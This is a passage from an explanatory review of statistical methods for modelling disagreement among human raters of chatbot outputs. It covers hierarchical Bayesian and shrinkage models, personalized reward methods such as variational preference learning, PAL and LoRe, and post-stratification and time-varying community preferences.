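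Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations of the two did. For East Asian women, the interaction lowered concern by 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.46, on a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The interaction for South Asian women raised it by 0.45, but its interval included zero. Age had a clear effect, with younger raters more likely to call a conversation unsafe.

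The results for Indigenous raters show both the value of full posteriors and the limits of a small sample. The model estimated that their chance of rating a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, a rise of 33 points compared with 11 for White raters, but only ten raters identified as Indigenous. Homan and colleagues also describe a "staggering" effect among Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education, but its 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 2.75, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in concern to a very large increase.

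Homan and colleagues found that adding the interactions hardly improved predictions of ratings. The interactions are more useful for showing which groups a developer might be failing than for predicting a particular person's ratings.

### Shrinking individual raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied empirical Bayes shrinkage to 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset in which participants scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on pooled PRISM comparisons first gave each reply a score r. PEBS then fitted a line for each person i:

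rating = aᵢ · r + bᵢ + noise.

Here bᵢ measures how generously the person rates, and aᵢ measures how much their rating rises when the reward model's score rises by 1. PEBS shrinks both numbers towards population averages, with the same form of weight as above. With so many raters, uncertainty about τ² hardly matters. It raised the error by only about 0.2% in Raj's simulations.

| Method | Typical error in predicted ratings | Change from one line for everyone |
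|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 points | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 points | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 points | −8.58% |

Most of the gain comes from treating people separately, and shrinkage adds 0.4 points. Adjusting only for how high each person tends to rate gives a 7.46% reduction, and Raj says this reduction appears even if the reward model's scores are shuffled. PEBS therefore mostly captures differences in how high people rate.

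It can't learn that someone prefers a different answer. If aᵢ is positive, the line keeps all the replies in the reward model's order, whatever the person's own preferences. Accuracy on pairs was therefore 68.34% with or without shrinkage. If the pooled reward scores a secular answer above a religious one, PEBS would predict that a devout rater prefers the secular answer too. (One person did have a slightly negative aᵢ, which reverses the order, but this did not change the measured accuracy.)

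The gain was smaller in harder tests. The reduction was 7.55% when predicting each person's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when predicting a whole conversation left out of the fit. With about three ratings per person, shrinkage did worse than using one line for everyone, so Raj recommends waiting until a person has given at least five ratings.

On MultiPref, where raters compare answers on a five-point scale, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%, while the forecast was 17.96%. Raj attributes the mismatch to the method's assumption that the data are normally distributed. The result suggests that PEBS may work less well on preference comparisons than on numerical ratings.

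PEBS also failed with some base models on HelpSteer2. That dataset doesn't identify its raters, so the experiment used five qualities of an answer, such as coherence and verbosity, in place of human raters. When Raj trained the reward model to predict coherence, PEBS cut the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3 but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. In a separate test on PRISM, PEBS reduced error with all three base models tested, one of which was a smaller Llama.

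Raj reports that shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%, and warns that it affects people with few ratings most. If minority participants give fewer ratings, the method will pull them hardest towards an average that mostly reflects others. The slope average also gives more weight to people whose own lines are more precise, and these people tend to have more ratings. PEBS shrinks a person's slope more if the replies they rated had similar reward scores, because it is hard to estimate from such replies how their ratings respond to the reward.

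### Why group differences don't predict individuals

Raj compared people's fitted lines with their age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency. After a correction for multiple tests, only the relationship between gender and generosity remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. This result and the differences that Homan and colleagues found can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other.

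Two groups of 697 people might have average gaps that differ by 0.4, while members of each group vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.05, so it would be easy to detect. But group membership would explain only 3.8% of the variation among individuals, and guessing each person's gap from their group's average rather than the overall average would reduce the typical error by 2%. The difference could still matter to a developer, because it shifts the average for hundreds of people in the same direction.

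Homan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The standard deviation between raters was about 0.85 in the model without demographics and 0.81 in the full intersectional model. (The published table gives these values in exponentiated form.) The comparison is rough, because 44 raters did not report their ethnicity and the full model probably excluded them. Still, raters with the same recorded demographics clearly disagreed a great deal.

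Raj looked for differences in how people convert a reward into a rating, while Homan and colleagues looked for differences in what people consider unsafe. Raj's six characteristics also don't include ethnicity, which is part of every interaction that Homan and colleagues tested. Raj's result is therefore good evidence that demographics can't replace individual data when predicting ratings, but weak evidence that communities agree about what is harmful.

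### Other models of disagreement

Several methods learn varied preferences from comparisons, but few of them are hierarchical Bayesian models.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), comes closest. A neural network reads several comparisons from one person and produces a distribution q over a hidden vector z, which summarizes that person's tastes. The reward model then scores outputs using z. For each person, training maximizes

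E[Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − KL(q ‖ p),

where the sum runs over that person's comparisons and p is a prior shared by everyone. This KL term is separate from the penalty on the policy. It keeps q close to p unless the person's choices justify a difference, so it acts as shrinkage. The model has a population level and a rater level but no communities, and the network only approximates the posterior. In tests with simulated users, it separated people with conflicting preferences whom a pooled reward would have averaged together.

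PAL, from Chen and colleagues (2024), describes each rater as a mixture of a few prototype preferences. It estimates the prototypes and each rater's mixing weights but provides no posterior for them. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so every rater must lie between the prototypes. If a small community wants something more extreme than any prototype, the model places its members at the nearest mixture. Collecting more of their judgments does not correct this, though it would reduce the effect of shrinkage.

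LoRe (Bose et al., 2025), like Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, gives each person weights on a small set of shared reward functions. Its tests measured how well it predicted held-out choices, including those of new users, but accurate predictions don't show that the reward functions match the values of real communities. Unless the method adds further constraints, a developer could replace two shared functions with their sum and difference and adjust everyone's weights to match, without changing anyone's rewards.

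*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a weighted collection of reward functions instead of a model of each rater. The collection is calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that rank A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. The paper shows that a small collection can represent varied preferences well without any record of who made which choice. But calibration doesn't determine which preferences occur together in the same people. If raters split evenly between A and B and between C and D, the functions that rank A above B could all rank C above D, or they could all rank D above C. Both collections would be calibrated, although they describe different communities.

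| Method | Data it needs | What it estimates | Hierarchical Bayesian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | Several comparisons from each identified rater | A distribution over each rater's tastes | Approximately, with no community level |
| PAL | Several comparisons from each identified rater | Shared prototypes and each rater's mixture of them | No |
| LoRe | Several comparisons from each identified rater | Shared reward functions and each rater's weights | No |
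| Pairwise calibrated rewards | The share of raters who prefer each output in a pair | A collection of rewards that reproduces those shares | No |

With any of the first three, a developer could estimate a known community's preferences by averaging its members' fitted rewards. But PAL and LoRe would not measure how uncertain that average is, which is what a small community most needs the developer to know.

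### From raters to the public

Even accurate estimates for each community can give a misleading total if the raters don't resemble the population. Post-stratification corrects this by weighting each group's estimate by its share of the population:

overall estimate = Σ (population share of group g) × (estimate for group g).

Suppose 80% of raters are under 40, and 70% of them choose A, compared with 40% of older raters. Overall, 64% of raters choose A. If half the intended users are under 40, the post-stratified estimate is 55%.

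Survey researchers often combine post-stratification with a multilevel model, because detailed groups quickly become too small to estimate alone. Two genders, eight ethnic categories, three age bands and two levels of education make 96 groups, so the 252 raters in the safety study would average fewer than three per group. A multilevel model can estimate even a group with no raters by combining the estimated effects of each characteristic. But that estimate uses no data from the group itself, so it won't reflect any unusual view the group's members hold.

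Post-stratification also requires each group's size. A census can supply the number of women over 60 but not the number of people who prefer blunt answers, so the method works poorly for communities that a model has inferred from choices. Like reweighting, it assumes that the raters in each group resemble the group's other members.

Like quotas, post-stratification corrects each group's share of the total but does not change how disagreements between groups are resolved. A developer who has estimated each community's preferences should therefore keep the estimates separate until choosing a rule for combining them.

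### Communities that change

To follow changing preferences, the model can let each community's gap move a little in every period:

θₖ(t) = θₖ(t − 1) + change, where change ~ Normal(0, q²).

The new estimate combines the previous one with the latest judgments. After a few periods, the weight on the latest judgments settles at a value that depends on q² and on how many judgments arrive. Non-Stationary DPO discounts old comparisons in a similar way, but here each community gets its own discount.

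Estimates for small communities then follow changes in preference more slowly. With q² = 0.04 a month and σ² = 4, the model gives a weight of 0.92 to the newest data from a community that supplies 1,000 independent judgments a month, and 0.27 to the newest data from one that supplies ten. If both communities suddenly change their minds by the same amount, the large community's estimate reflects 92% of the change within a month, while the small community's reflects 27% after the first month and only 61% by the third.

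A hierarchical model can shorten this delay by learning how communities' preferences tend to change together. If most communities have shifted towards A, it can move the small community's estimate towards A before that community has supplied much new evidence. This helps if the small community has shifted too, but otherwise it introduces an error that will take a while to correct at ten judgments a month. Without anchor comparisons, the model also can't distinguish a change in values from rater drift.

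Statisticians have long had some of the necessary tools, such as the Bradley–Terry models cited by Fang and colleagues, in which the utility of each compared object changes over time. Fang and colleagues also write that the statistical theory of differences between raters remains largely open, even without accounting for change over time.

No one appears to have tested community parameters that change over time on a stream of real preference judgments. Son and colleagues simulated the drift in their experiments and didn't fit separate communities, while the demonstration of Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment used invented raters from three centuries. Raj's test on later ratings used real people, and the small loss of accuracy suggests that they used the scale fairly consistently over time. But the test kept each person's line fixed, so it can't show how well a model would follow a community whose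 preferences had changed.
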